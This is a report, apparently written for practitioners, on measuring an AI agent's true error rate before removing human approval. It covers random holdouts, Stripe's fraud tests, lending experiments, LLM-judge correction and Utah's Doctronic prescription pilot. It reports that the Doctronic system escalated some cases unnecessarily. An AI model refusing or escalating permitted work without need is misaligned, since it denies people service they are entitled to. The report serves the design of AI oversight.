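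After 250 cases without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 1.2%, and after 3,000 it is 0.1%. A 1.2% rate would mean 98 mistakes in 8,200 refunds, but the limit is not a forecast, and the true number could be close to zero. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, warn that using the upper limit as a cautious estimate can backfire in later calculations, and recommend using what people already know about the risk. If the retailer used the upper limit as its estimate, it might keep approval for a new, safe type of refund with 250 clean cases but remove it for a type with a measured error rate of 1%.

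The rule also shows why a holdout can't rule out rare, severe harm. Suppose the agent sends a customer's payment details to a stranger once in 10,000 requests, and each leak costs 100,000 dollars. Leaks would then cost an average of 10 dollars per request, compared with 1.90 dollars for ordinary wrong refunds, which occur in 3.8% of requests and cost 50 dollars each. Yet there is a 74% chance that 3,000 requests would include no leaks. To show that leaks happen less than once in 10,000 requests, the retailer would need 30,000 requests without one, which would take 50 months at 600 a month. By then it would probably have replaced the model several times.

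The value cap and the exclusion of irreversible actions make this worse, because they keep many of the worst possible mistakes out of the sample. For example, a good result for refunds under 300 dollars is not evidence about refunds of 3,000 dollars.

### Suspected fraud that Stripe let through

Stripe, a payments company, has tested its fraud filter with a random sample of this kind, as Manapat explains in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk recorded in 2018. The filter gives each payment a risk score and blocks those with high scores. Cardholders don't dispute blocked payments, so Stripe can't see whether blocking them was right. To find out, it let through a small random share of the payments the filter would have blocked.

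Manapat illustrates the calculation with invented numbers. Of a million payments, 100,000 score above 50 and would normally be blocked. Stripe lets 5% of them through, and 4,000 of those 5,000 turn out to be fraudulent. Each represents 20 flagged payments, so the filter flags about 80,000 fraudulent payments. Another 10,000 fraudulent payments score below 50 and go through. The filter's catch rate is therefore 80,000 out of 90,000, or 89%, and 80% of the payments it flags are fraudulent. Approval logs don't show the equivalent catch rate for approvers.

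Releasing a flat 5% wastes money on payments that are almost certainly fraudulent, so Stripe made the chance of release fall as the score rises. In Manapat's example, a payment that scores 55 has a 30% chance of going through, one that scores 65 has a 20% chance, and one that scores 100 might have a 1 in 10,000 chance. He compares this to a budget of, say, 10,000 dollars a month for fraud that a company knowingly lets through, which it should spend where the filter is least certain.

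Giving some actions a very small chance of release makes the resulting estimates unstable. When Stripe first tracked its filter this way over a moving 90-day window, the estimates fluctuated because a single payment with a weight of 10,000 could enter or leave the window. A retailer that let only 1 in 1,000 of its riskiest refunds run would save money, but one mistake among them would count as 1,000 mistakes in its estimate.

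Two other details also apply to agents. A fraudster may try the same card ten times, so Manapat recommends sampling whole payment sessions rather than single payments. Disputes take time to arrive, so in his example he waits 60 days before using the outcomes.

### Loans to applicants whom lenders would have refused

Monedo, an online lender, approved 1,967 small loans in Spain at random, including some it would normally have refused. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) reports that 66% of these borrowers fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of borrowers accepted in the usual way. With this many loans, the 66% is accurate to about two percentage points. Monedo normally accepted 20% to 40% of applicants, so if the random sample resembles its usual applicants, roughly 73% to 84% of the people it refused would have fallen behind.

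Kozodoi and colleagues also used the random loans to compare methods of correcting a biased record. They predicted a scoring model's AUROC with each method, without using the random loans, then checked the predictions against the model's AUROC on the random sample. Testing the model only on accepted applicants gave a typical error of 0.123. Reweighting those applicants was no better, at 0.128. A Bayesian method that assigned probable outcomes to the refused applicants had an error of 0.011. Statistical correction can therefore work well, but Monedo needed the random loans to find out which method was accurate.

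Karlan and Zinman (2008), in *Expanding Credit Access*, worked with a South African lender that charged about 200% annual interest. Loan officers sorted the applicants they had refused into marginal and egregious cases. For each marginal case, the officer's computer then randomly displayed "approve" or "still reject". The sample had 787 applicants, according to Innovations for Poverty Action.

Managers had told officers to follow the computer, but officers made the loan in only 53% of the cases it marked for approval. Their pay gave them a reason to avoid risk. The researchers compared applicants the computer had marked for approval with those it hadn't, because comparing people who got loans with people who didn't would have let the officers' judgment bias the results again. Only about half of the first group had received a loan, so the researchers roughly doubled the difference between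 the groups to estimate the effect of a loan.

The loans seem to have been profitable, though less so than the lender's ordinary ones. Applicants the computer picked were more likely to keep their jobs, had higher incomes and went hungry less often, but they also reported more depression and stress. Refusing a case can hurt people too, so releasing some cases at random does not necessarily leave people worse off on average.

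### Nothing comparable published for AI agents

As of October 2026, there appears to be no published study in which an organisation let a random sample of an AI agent's real actions skip approval and measured the outcomes. Researchers do test agents on "held-out" cases, but these are cases they set aside while tuning the system, not actions exempted from approval. Pal and Bhattacharya tested their simulated purchasing agent this way on old process logs, where none of its actions took effect.

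The Taobao experiment came closer, because it involved real customers and random assignment. But it randomized which workers supervised an agent, and those workers could take over any of the agent's chats. Taobao also considered fewer than 10% of chats suitable for the agent, according to Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*.

Other organisations release agents in stages. In Utah, an AI system made by Doctronic handles requests to renew prescriptions. Fortune (2026) reports that doctors review the first 250 renewals in each medication category, but Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes live review for the first 250 patients and later review for the next 1,000. In both accounts, whether a doctor checks a case first depends on when it arrives, so early and late patients may differ.

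Seven months into the pilot, doctors were still reviewing every renewal, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. They had agreed with 91% of the system's recommendations to renew. A second doctor reviewed the cases where the first withheld approval, and counting either doctor's acceptance brought the figure to 97%. Because the second doctor saw only those cases, the extra review could only raise the figure. The doctors also work for Doctronic, though the state has begun an independent review.

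Doctronic plans to check 10% of cases in the second phase. If it picks them at random, it can use them to estimate how often the system is wrong when it acts alone. But by then the other 90% of patients will also have gone without a doctor's prior approval. If Doctronic instead let only a random sample of cases run without approval, it could collect the same evidence while doctors still approved most cases in advance.

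The software company Salesforce opened its customer service agent to 10% of logged-in users in the first week and read fewer than 150 conversations by hand. A partial release like this works as a holdout only if the users are picked at random. Even then, 150 conversations without a failure would still be consistent with a failure rate as high as 2%.

### Harm to the customers in the sample

A holdout exposes some customers to mistakes that an approver would have stopped. In the refund example, the agent makes 34 mistakes in 600 requests. If approvers catch 80% of its errors and staff get 8% of hard requests wrong, about 16 of the 600 would have gone wrong without the holdout. The holdout therefore adds about 18 wrong refunds, most of them on hard requests that staff would otherwise have handled. Letting the agent handle all 10,000 requests unsupervised, without a test first, would cause 380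 wrong refunds in the first month.

The retailer can reduce the harm from these 18 mistakes. Reviewers check all 600 cases anyway, which takes about 100 hours at ten minutes each, and they can correct each mistake after recording it. The retailer can also tell the customer the amount and hold the payment for a day, so that either can cancel it. A cancelled refund still counts as wrong if the agent got it wrong. Clerks shouldn't use that day to check every payment, because that would bring back approval.

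Customers in the random sample haven't agreed to take part, and the South African lender did not tell applicants that chance had played a role. A retailer can at least announce that an AI system decides some small refunds without a prior check, and offer an easy way to reach a person. Compensation can't make up for some mistakes, such as a wrong drug dose, so actions that could cause them should be left out of the sample.

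*Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) examines when to stop experimenting. It analyses an organisation that accepts or refuses cases of one kind and sees outcomes only for those it accepts. If the organisation values the near future more than the distant future, its best policy is to accept leniently at first, because it learns most from early outcomes, then become stricter and stop accepting cases for good if results are poor. If only the long-run average matters, it should always keep some chance of accepting a case. Wei assumes that the success rate never changes, but an agent's success rate can change with every new model, which is a further reason to keep a small holdout running.

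### Staff who intervene and cases that affect one another

Clerks may undo the random selection, as the loan officers did. If they open 30% of the holdout cases and fix 80% of the errors in them before anyone records those errors, the measured error rate falls from 3.8% to 2.9%. The retailer can reduce this interference by hiding from staff which refunds skipped approval (blinding). The reviewers who judge outcomes should also see unapproved and approved refunds mixed together.

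Blinding won't be perfect, since an approver may notice that a refund never appeared in her queue. Staff must also remain free to stop a serious mistake. If they pull cases out of the holdout, the retailer should keep those cases in the count and judge the agent's original action, because dropping them would remove the cases that worried people most. If nobody can tell what the agent would have done, the retailer can calculate the error rate twice, once counting all the missing cases as right and once counting them all as wrong.

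A holdout of individual cases also can't reveal problems that appear only when many unapproved actions run together, such as promising the same coffee machine to several customers. To measure these, the retailer can let the agent handle every request without approval on randomly chosen days and require approval for every action on the others. If different teams manage separate products and stock, it can randomise teams instead.

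Grouping cases by day makes each one less informative, because cases on the same day share stock levels, promotions and software faults. The variance of the estimated error rate grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases in a group and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With 333 requests a day and a ρ of 0.02, the factor is 7.6. Ten unapproved days would cover about 3,330 requests and produce 127 wrong refunds, but would estimate the error rate only as precisely as about 440 independent cases. The retailer should therefore try individual cases first, and whole days only if those go well. It may also need a gap between approved and unapproved days, since machines oversold on Monday cause complaints on Tuesday.

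*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes how to test agents that revise their own prompts or settings. It similarly cautions against treating several tasks from one shared history as independent. It also calls for recording irreversible side effects and any actions taken to compensate for them.

### Using the holdout to check a cheaper judge

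A language model can judge thousands of refunds for little money, but it makes mistakes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows how to correct for them with a smaller set of cases where the right answer is known. An unsupervised holdout can provide that set. The same method works for quick human judgments, such as a clerk's one-minute check.

Write d for the share of wrong actions that the judge flags, b for the share of correct actions it flags by mistake, and g for the share it flags overall. If e is the agent's true error rate, then g = ed + (1 − e)b, and so

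e = (g − b) / (d − b).

Suppose the model judges the 600 holdout refunds without seeing the outcomes. It flags 28 of the 34 wrong ones (82%) and 28 of the 566 correct ones (4.9%). The next month it judges all 10,000 of the agent's proposals, including shadow runs on requests that staff kept, and flags 789 of them. The formula then puts the agent's error rate at 3.8%, compared with the 7.9% of proposals that the model flagged.

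The judge doubled the apparent error rate because most refunds are correct, so even a low false-alarm rate produces more false alarms than real errors flagged. With a less accurate agent, missed errors can outnumber false alarms and make the agent look better than it is. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a judge that misses 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones overstates accuracy when true accuracy is below 75% and understates it when true accuracy is above 75%.

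By Lee and colleagues' variance formula, the corrected estimate has an interval of about 2.4 points either way, wider than the 1.3 points from the holdout alone. Most of the width comes from uncertainty about the false-alarm rate. The retailer can narrow the interval to about 1.2 points by measuring that rate on 5,000 refunds that approvers accepted. This works because nearly all of those refunds were right, though the few wrong ones would make the estimate slightly too low. Wrong actions with known outcomes are harder to find, but the holdout provides some that no approver has filtered.

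Once the retailer knows the judge's two rates, it can reuse them in later months with fewer new unapproved cases. The correction still works if the agent's error rate changes, as long as the judge still flags wrong and correct actions at the same rates. Those rates may change when the retailer changes the agent's model, because the new agent may make mistakes that the judge is worse at recognising. The retailer should therefore take a fresh holdout whenever it changes the agent. The judge may also be wrong more often on hard requests than on easy ones, so the retailer should calibrate it separately for each type.

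## How the errors combine in a decision to remove approval

The refund example has produced four error rates for the same agent, each correct for the cases it counts:

| What the retailer counts | Wrong refunds | Error rate | Compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved refunds, after staff repairs | 11 of 8,112 | 0.14% | |
| Approved refunds, before repairs | 22 of 8,112 | 0.27% | 2.0 times |
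| All proposals on the cases it received | 110 of 8,200 | 1.34% | 4.9 times |
| All requests, with the agent alone | 380 of 10,000 | 3.8% | 2.8 times |

The last rate is about 28 times the first. A retailer that accepts up to 1% wrong refunds would remove approval based on either of the first two rates, but keep it based on either of the last two.

The approvers account for the largest proportional increase in wrong refunds. Ratios are a better guide here than counts because they hardly change with the order of the rows. In the current order, routing adds 270 wrong refunds and the approvers account for only 88. If the retailer first gave the agent all 10,000 requests and kept its approvers, wrong refunds would rise from 22 to 76, and removing the approvers would then add 304.

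The ranking changes with the catch rate and the routing. The table compares the original example with two variations. In the first, approvers catch only 20% of errors. In the second, they still catch 80%, but staff keep 400 hard requests instead of 1,800.

| Error rate | Original example | Catch rate of 20% | Staff keep 400 hard requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved refunds, after repairs | 0.14% | 0.54% | 0.34% |
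| Approved refunds, before repairs | 0.27% | 1.08% | 0.68% |
| All proposals on cases received | 1.34% | 1.34% | 3.33% |
| All requests, agent alone | 3.8% | 3.8% | 3.8% |

With careless approvers, routing becomes the largest factor (2.8) and approval the smallest (1.2). The two are equal at a catch rate of about 65%, so a retailer that doesn't know its catch rate can't tell which factor is largest. With lighter routing, approval is still the largest factor at 4.9, and routing falls to 1.1.

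These figures assume that approvers never reject a correct refund. If they reject enough correct work, the record can understate the agent's performance, as in some of the imaging studies. The 3.8% figure applies only if the agent takes over every request. For long tasks, the approvers' factor also includes compounding errors.

### Promoting the task types that look best

Even perfect measurements can lead to a bad decision if the retailer uses them to choose which types of task no longer need approval. Suppose the agent handles 20 types of task, such as address changes and duplicate charges, and gets exactly 2% of each type wrong. Reviewers who make no mistakes check 100 cases of each type, and the retailer removes approval for every type with no errors.

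Each type has a 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, chance of showing no errors, so about 2.7 of the 20 types will pass. Their measured error rate is 0%, but the agent's true error rate on them is 2% both before and after promotion. A manager who sees the measured rate rise might wrongly conclude that removing approval made the agent worse. If the retailer allows one error per type, about eight types pass with an average measured rate of 0.7%, which also rises to 2% after promotion.

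This effect combines with the approvers' filtering of errors. If approvers catch 80% of errors and the retailer counts only the ones they miss, about 13 of the 20 types will have a clean record.

Choosing the types with the best records makes sense when their true error rates differ. Suppose the agent's error rate is 0.5% on ten types and 3.5% on the other ten. On average, about 6.3 types would then show no errors, nearly all of them from the better ten, and their mean true error rate would be 0.6%. The retailer has chosen well but should still expect some errors.

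To distinguish real differences from luck, the retailer can compare the spread of the measured rates with the spread that chance would produce. An adjusted estimate for each type is

adjusted rate = overall rate + B × (measured rate − overall rate),

where B = 1 − (variance due to chance) / (variance of the measured rates). If all types are equally good, B is close to 0 and every type gets an estimate near 2%. In the example with two kinds of type, B is about 0.54, so a type with no errors gets an estimate of 0.9%. With only 20 types, B itself is uncertain. A simpler safeguard is to test the chosen types again on fresh cases and ignore the results that led to their selection.

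### Checking until the record looks good

Checking one type repeatedly can also produce a lucky result. Suppose the agent gets 2% of address changes wrong, and the retailer checks each new batch of 100 and promotes the agent after the first batch with no errors. The chance of promotion is 51% within five batches and 82% within 12. Without a limit on the number of batches, the retailer will eventually promote the agent, even though the agent has not improved.

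Weber and Taneja's promotion rule carries this risk because it repeats its tests on each new window. To control it, the retailer can fix the number of checks in advance. If it checks once, requiring 149 clean cases keeps the chance of promoting an agent with a 2% error rate below 5%. If it allows up to 12 checks on separate batches, it has to require 272 clean cases in each to stay below the same 5% limit. An agent with a 0.5% error rate would still have a 97% chance of passing at least one of the 12.

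Teams often revise an agent after a failed check. If the revision is substantial, they can reasonably set aside the earlier cases because those came from a different agent. But a team that changes one line of the instructions and restarts the count may only be giving the same agent another try.

### Utah's prescription pilot

The Doctronic pilot in Utah shows how these problems arise in a real decision. A patient who wants to renew a prescription proves her identity and photographs the prescription label. The system checks her prescription history and asks about side effects, other medicines and recent illness. It then recommends a renewal or passes the case to a doctor. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

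The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title, sets out three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, renewals can go straight to the pharmacy, and doctors review every decision afterwards.
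3. From then on, doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

Fierce Healthcare describes the second phase as a check on 10% of cases, but the agreement reserves sampling for the third.

The agreement also shows that the original threshold was 250 patients. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the state has since changed the rule so that each group of medications advances separately after 250 prescriptions in that group, which matches what Fortune reported in January. The state's page describes the old threshold as 250 prescriptions in total, which contradicts the agreement.

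The change matters because the list covers about 190 drugs, and under the original rule, a drug that hardly anyone had requested could move to the second phase along with the rest. If the new groups match the nine drug classes in the agreement, doctors will review at least 2,250 prescriptions in advance. But running nine separate tests also makes it more likely that at least one group will look good by chance.

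The agreement lists measures such as the rate at which doctors agree with the system, but sets no pass marks for them. The Utah Department of Commerce has set pass marks for Legion Health, another company with a renewal pilot. Doctors must agree with Legion's system on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. A pass mark makes it harder to redefine success after seeing the results, but a system will still meet it if its reviewers agree with everything.

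### The first five months

The state published five months of results in May 2026. Converted to 100 requests, the percentages in Fierce Healthcare's account come to roughly this:

| What happened | Requests |
|---|---|
| System recommended renewal and the first doctor agreed | 66 |
| System recommended renewal, the first doctor wanted more information, and the second accepted it | 4 |
| System recommended renewal and neither doctor accepted it | 2 |
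| System passed the case to a doctor, who agreed with that | 19 |
| System passed the case to a doctor, who found that overcautious | 9 |

The system therefore recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated 28%. The first of Doctronic's doctors agreed with 66 of the 72 recommended renewals, which is the 91% agreement rate. The second doctor agreed with four more, which brings the rate to 97%. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* adds that in the disputed 9% the first doctor wanted information such as confirmatory lab results, so a disagreement did not necessarily mean the renewal was wrong.

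A fairer figure than the 97% would require a second doctor to also review some of the 66 that the first accepted. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, reports that doctors agreed with the system as often as with each other. That suggests the system's judgments are within the normal range, though doctors who agree can still be wrong.

The risk ratings come from an earlier update, about three months after the launch. Doctronic used a published scale to rate the cases where its system and the doctors disagreed, and placed them all between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk", according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. The ratings can't include mistakes that both the system and the doctor missed.

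In a letter dated 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected that it had learned of the pilot only after the system went live. It argued that every refill needs a clinical reassessment and recommended suspending the pilot immediately.

The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) argues that the pilot already meets the standard of care because a doctor reviews every renewal. This review is a good reason not to suspend the first phase, but it doesn't support moving to the second, when renewals no longer wait for a doctor's review. The American College of Physicians has urged the board to oppose autonomous renewals until there is independently validated evidence that they are safe and effective.

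Seven months into the partnership, the pilot was still in its first phase. In October 2026, the state announced agreements with two large health systems and three more companies, with third-party evaluators to help oversee the work, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). Doctronic's initial term ends the same month. The state does not yet appear to have publicly announced that it has extended that term or approved the second phase.

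### What each phase of the pilot can measure

The first phase gives better evidence about escalation than most approval stages because doctors judge both the cases the system kept and the ones it handed over. By the first doctor's judgment, about 26 of every 100 requests needed a person or more information, and the system escalated 19 of them, or 75%. Excluding the disputed cases that a second doctor accepted, it escalated 19 of 21, or 90%. Either way, about 31% of its escalations were unnecessary.

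Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more of the cases where it was overcautious. That could help patients, but it would move as many as nine in every 100 requests from escalation to renewal. The company should test the tuned system on new cases, since a threshold chosen to fit past cases will probably perform better on them than on new ones.

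The first phase can't show how many mistakes the doctors missed. They judged each renewal on the information the system had gathered, so if it missed a patient's new kidney disease, the doctor may not have known either. Planted errors could test whether doctors notice a dangerous drug combination in the file, but not whether they notice a fact that nobody collected.

A memo from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) suggests a way to find such gaps. It recommends that Doctronic encourage, but not require, patients to share their health records or book a free video visit. An independent doctor could then use the shared records to judge recommendations the system made without seeing them. Patients who agree to share may differ from those who refuse, but these reviews would still reveal some errors that the current ones can't.

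According to the memo, it is also unknown how patients who choose to use the system differ from other patients. Results from early users may not apply to people who start using the service once it is better known. The drug list limits the range of cases too.

The second phase would add evidence about what happens when no doctor checks a renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. Doctors would still review every decision for those 1,000 patients afterward, so nobody would choose which to examine. When they found an error, they could record it and then contact the patient, as long as the state counts the original decision as wrong. Pharmacists could still question a renewal, and the state should also count the mistakes they stop.

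Reviewing the same file later doesn't supply facts missing from it, though. To get those, the state would need to track patients' side effects, hospital visits and missed doses. Even if 1,000 patients had no serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be about 0.3%. In the third phase, if the system issued 2,000 renewals a month and doctors reviewed 5% of them, the reviewed sample would contain no errors in more than a third of months, even with an overall error rate of 1%.

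### The harm of waiting

Requiring a doctor's approval can also harm patients if it delays their medicine. The memo cites an estimate linking missed medication to about 125,000 US deaths a year. New patients in Utah may wait weeks or months for an appointment, and by one estimate 22% of the state's adults have no primary care provider.

The memo also argues that ordinary renewals are a more realistic comparison than ideal ones, and that demanding a near-perfect system could leave patients with something worse. Covering clinicians often approve renewals from a queue with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists can already dispense some emergency refills without the prescriber's authorisation. The office concedes that the comparison is incomplete, since a pharmacist may know the patient, and missing medical history matters most in long-term illness.

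These are good reasons to run the pilot, but weaker reasons to remove prior review. The 125,000 deaths include people who missed medication for many reasons, including cost, and patients can already use the system in its first phase. Doctronic's other co-founder, Matt Pavelle, told Fortune that the process almost always takes less than 30 minutes. If that includes the doctor's review, removing the review would almost always save a patient less than half an hour. The larger saving is in doctors' time, which would matter more if the service grows to the tens of thousands of patients its founders expect and reviews back up.

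### Evidence to collect before promotion

Before it removes approval, an organisation needs evidence on each way the record can mislead it:

| Source of error | Evidence to collect |
|---|---|
| Approvers stop wrong proposals | Independent judgments of raw proposals, and a measured catch rate |
| Approvers spoil correct proposals | The same judgments, applied to rejections and edits |
| People correct the agent during a task | Whole tasks in which the agent works without corrections |
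| Staff repair mistakes afterwards | Outcomes before repair, and the time each repair takes |
| Staff keep the hard cases | A count of all cases, with shadow runs or a holdout on the kept ones |
| Approvers make escalation unnecessary | Tests with missing facts, using the agent's final instructions and realistic waits for an answer |
| Review limits speed and volume | Load tests, then a rollout in stages with working limits |
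| The organisation picks the best types or checks repeatedly | Fresh cases for the chosen types, and a fixed number of checks |
| Severe failures are too rare to appear | Limits on what the agent can do, and expert judgment about which actions to exclude |

An organisation doesn't need all of this for every action. If mistakes are minor and easy to reverse, a small holdout with reviewed outcomes may be enough. If a failure could be severe, a clean record may never be sufficient. Utah's office proposed removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, because clinicians considered it too risky, and has since removed it without waiting for a patient to be harmed.

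Suppose the retailer will accept an error rate of up to 2% from its refund agent. In the holdout, the agent's error rate on all requests was 3.8%, with an interval from 2.5% to 5.1%, so the retailer should not promote it for everything. On easy requests, the agent made four mistakes in 400, or 1%. That is promising, but the interval runs from about 0.3% to 2.5%, which still extends above the limit. If the retailer tests 800 new easy requests and finds eight mistakes, the upper end falls just below 2%. It could then promote the agent for easy requests and keep approval for hard ones, provided the routing rules can separate the two. Adding cases to the first 400 until the result passes would be another form of repeated checking.

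### When to restore approval

The retailer should decide before promotion what would bring approval back, because later it will have reasons to explain bad results away. Four triggers would cover most of the risks in the refund example:

- **A severe event:** one leak of payment details, or any other failure on a list the retailer has drawn up in advance.
- **A change in the agent:** a new model, new tools or a substantial change to the instructions, until the agent passes a new test.
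- **A change in the work:** hard requests exceed the share the retailer tested for, or volume rises above the tested level.
- **A rise in errors:** too many mistakes in a random sample that reviewers check every month.

The last trigger needs a numerical threshold. Suppose the agent gets 1% of easy requests wrong, reviewers check 200 a month, and finding six or more mistakes in a month restores approval. The chance of a false alarm is then 1.6% in any month and about 18% over a year. If the true error rate rises to 3%, the trigger has a 56% chance of firing in the first month and an 80% chance within two. A lower threshold would detect the change sooner but cause more false alarms. Complaints and automatic checks have to catch faults that need a response in less than a month.

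In Utah's newer pilots, AI systems help treat conditions such as mild acne. Under the rules for these pilots, a critical failure, data breach or severe adverse event automatically pauses autonomous treatment and returns every case to a doctor, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The state can end Doctronic's pilot at any time, for any reason, under their agreement.

Restoring approval would also take staff about 137 hours a month, at a minute per refund, for the requests the agent used to receive. If the retailer has already moved its approvers to other work, it has to hold refunds until it finds replacements or let the agent continue unchecked. It should therefore keep enough trained staff to resume approvals, and count their wages as part of the cost of running the agent without approval.
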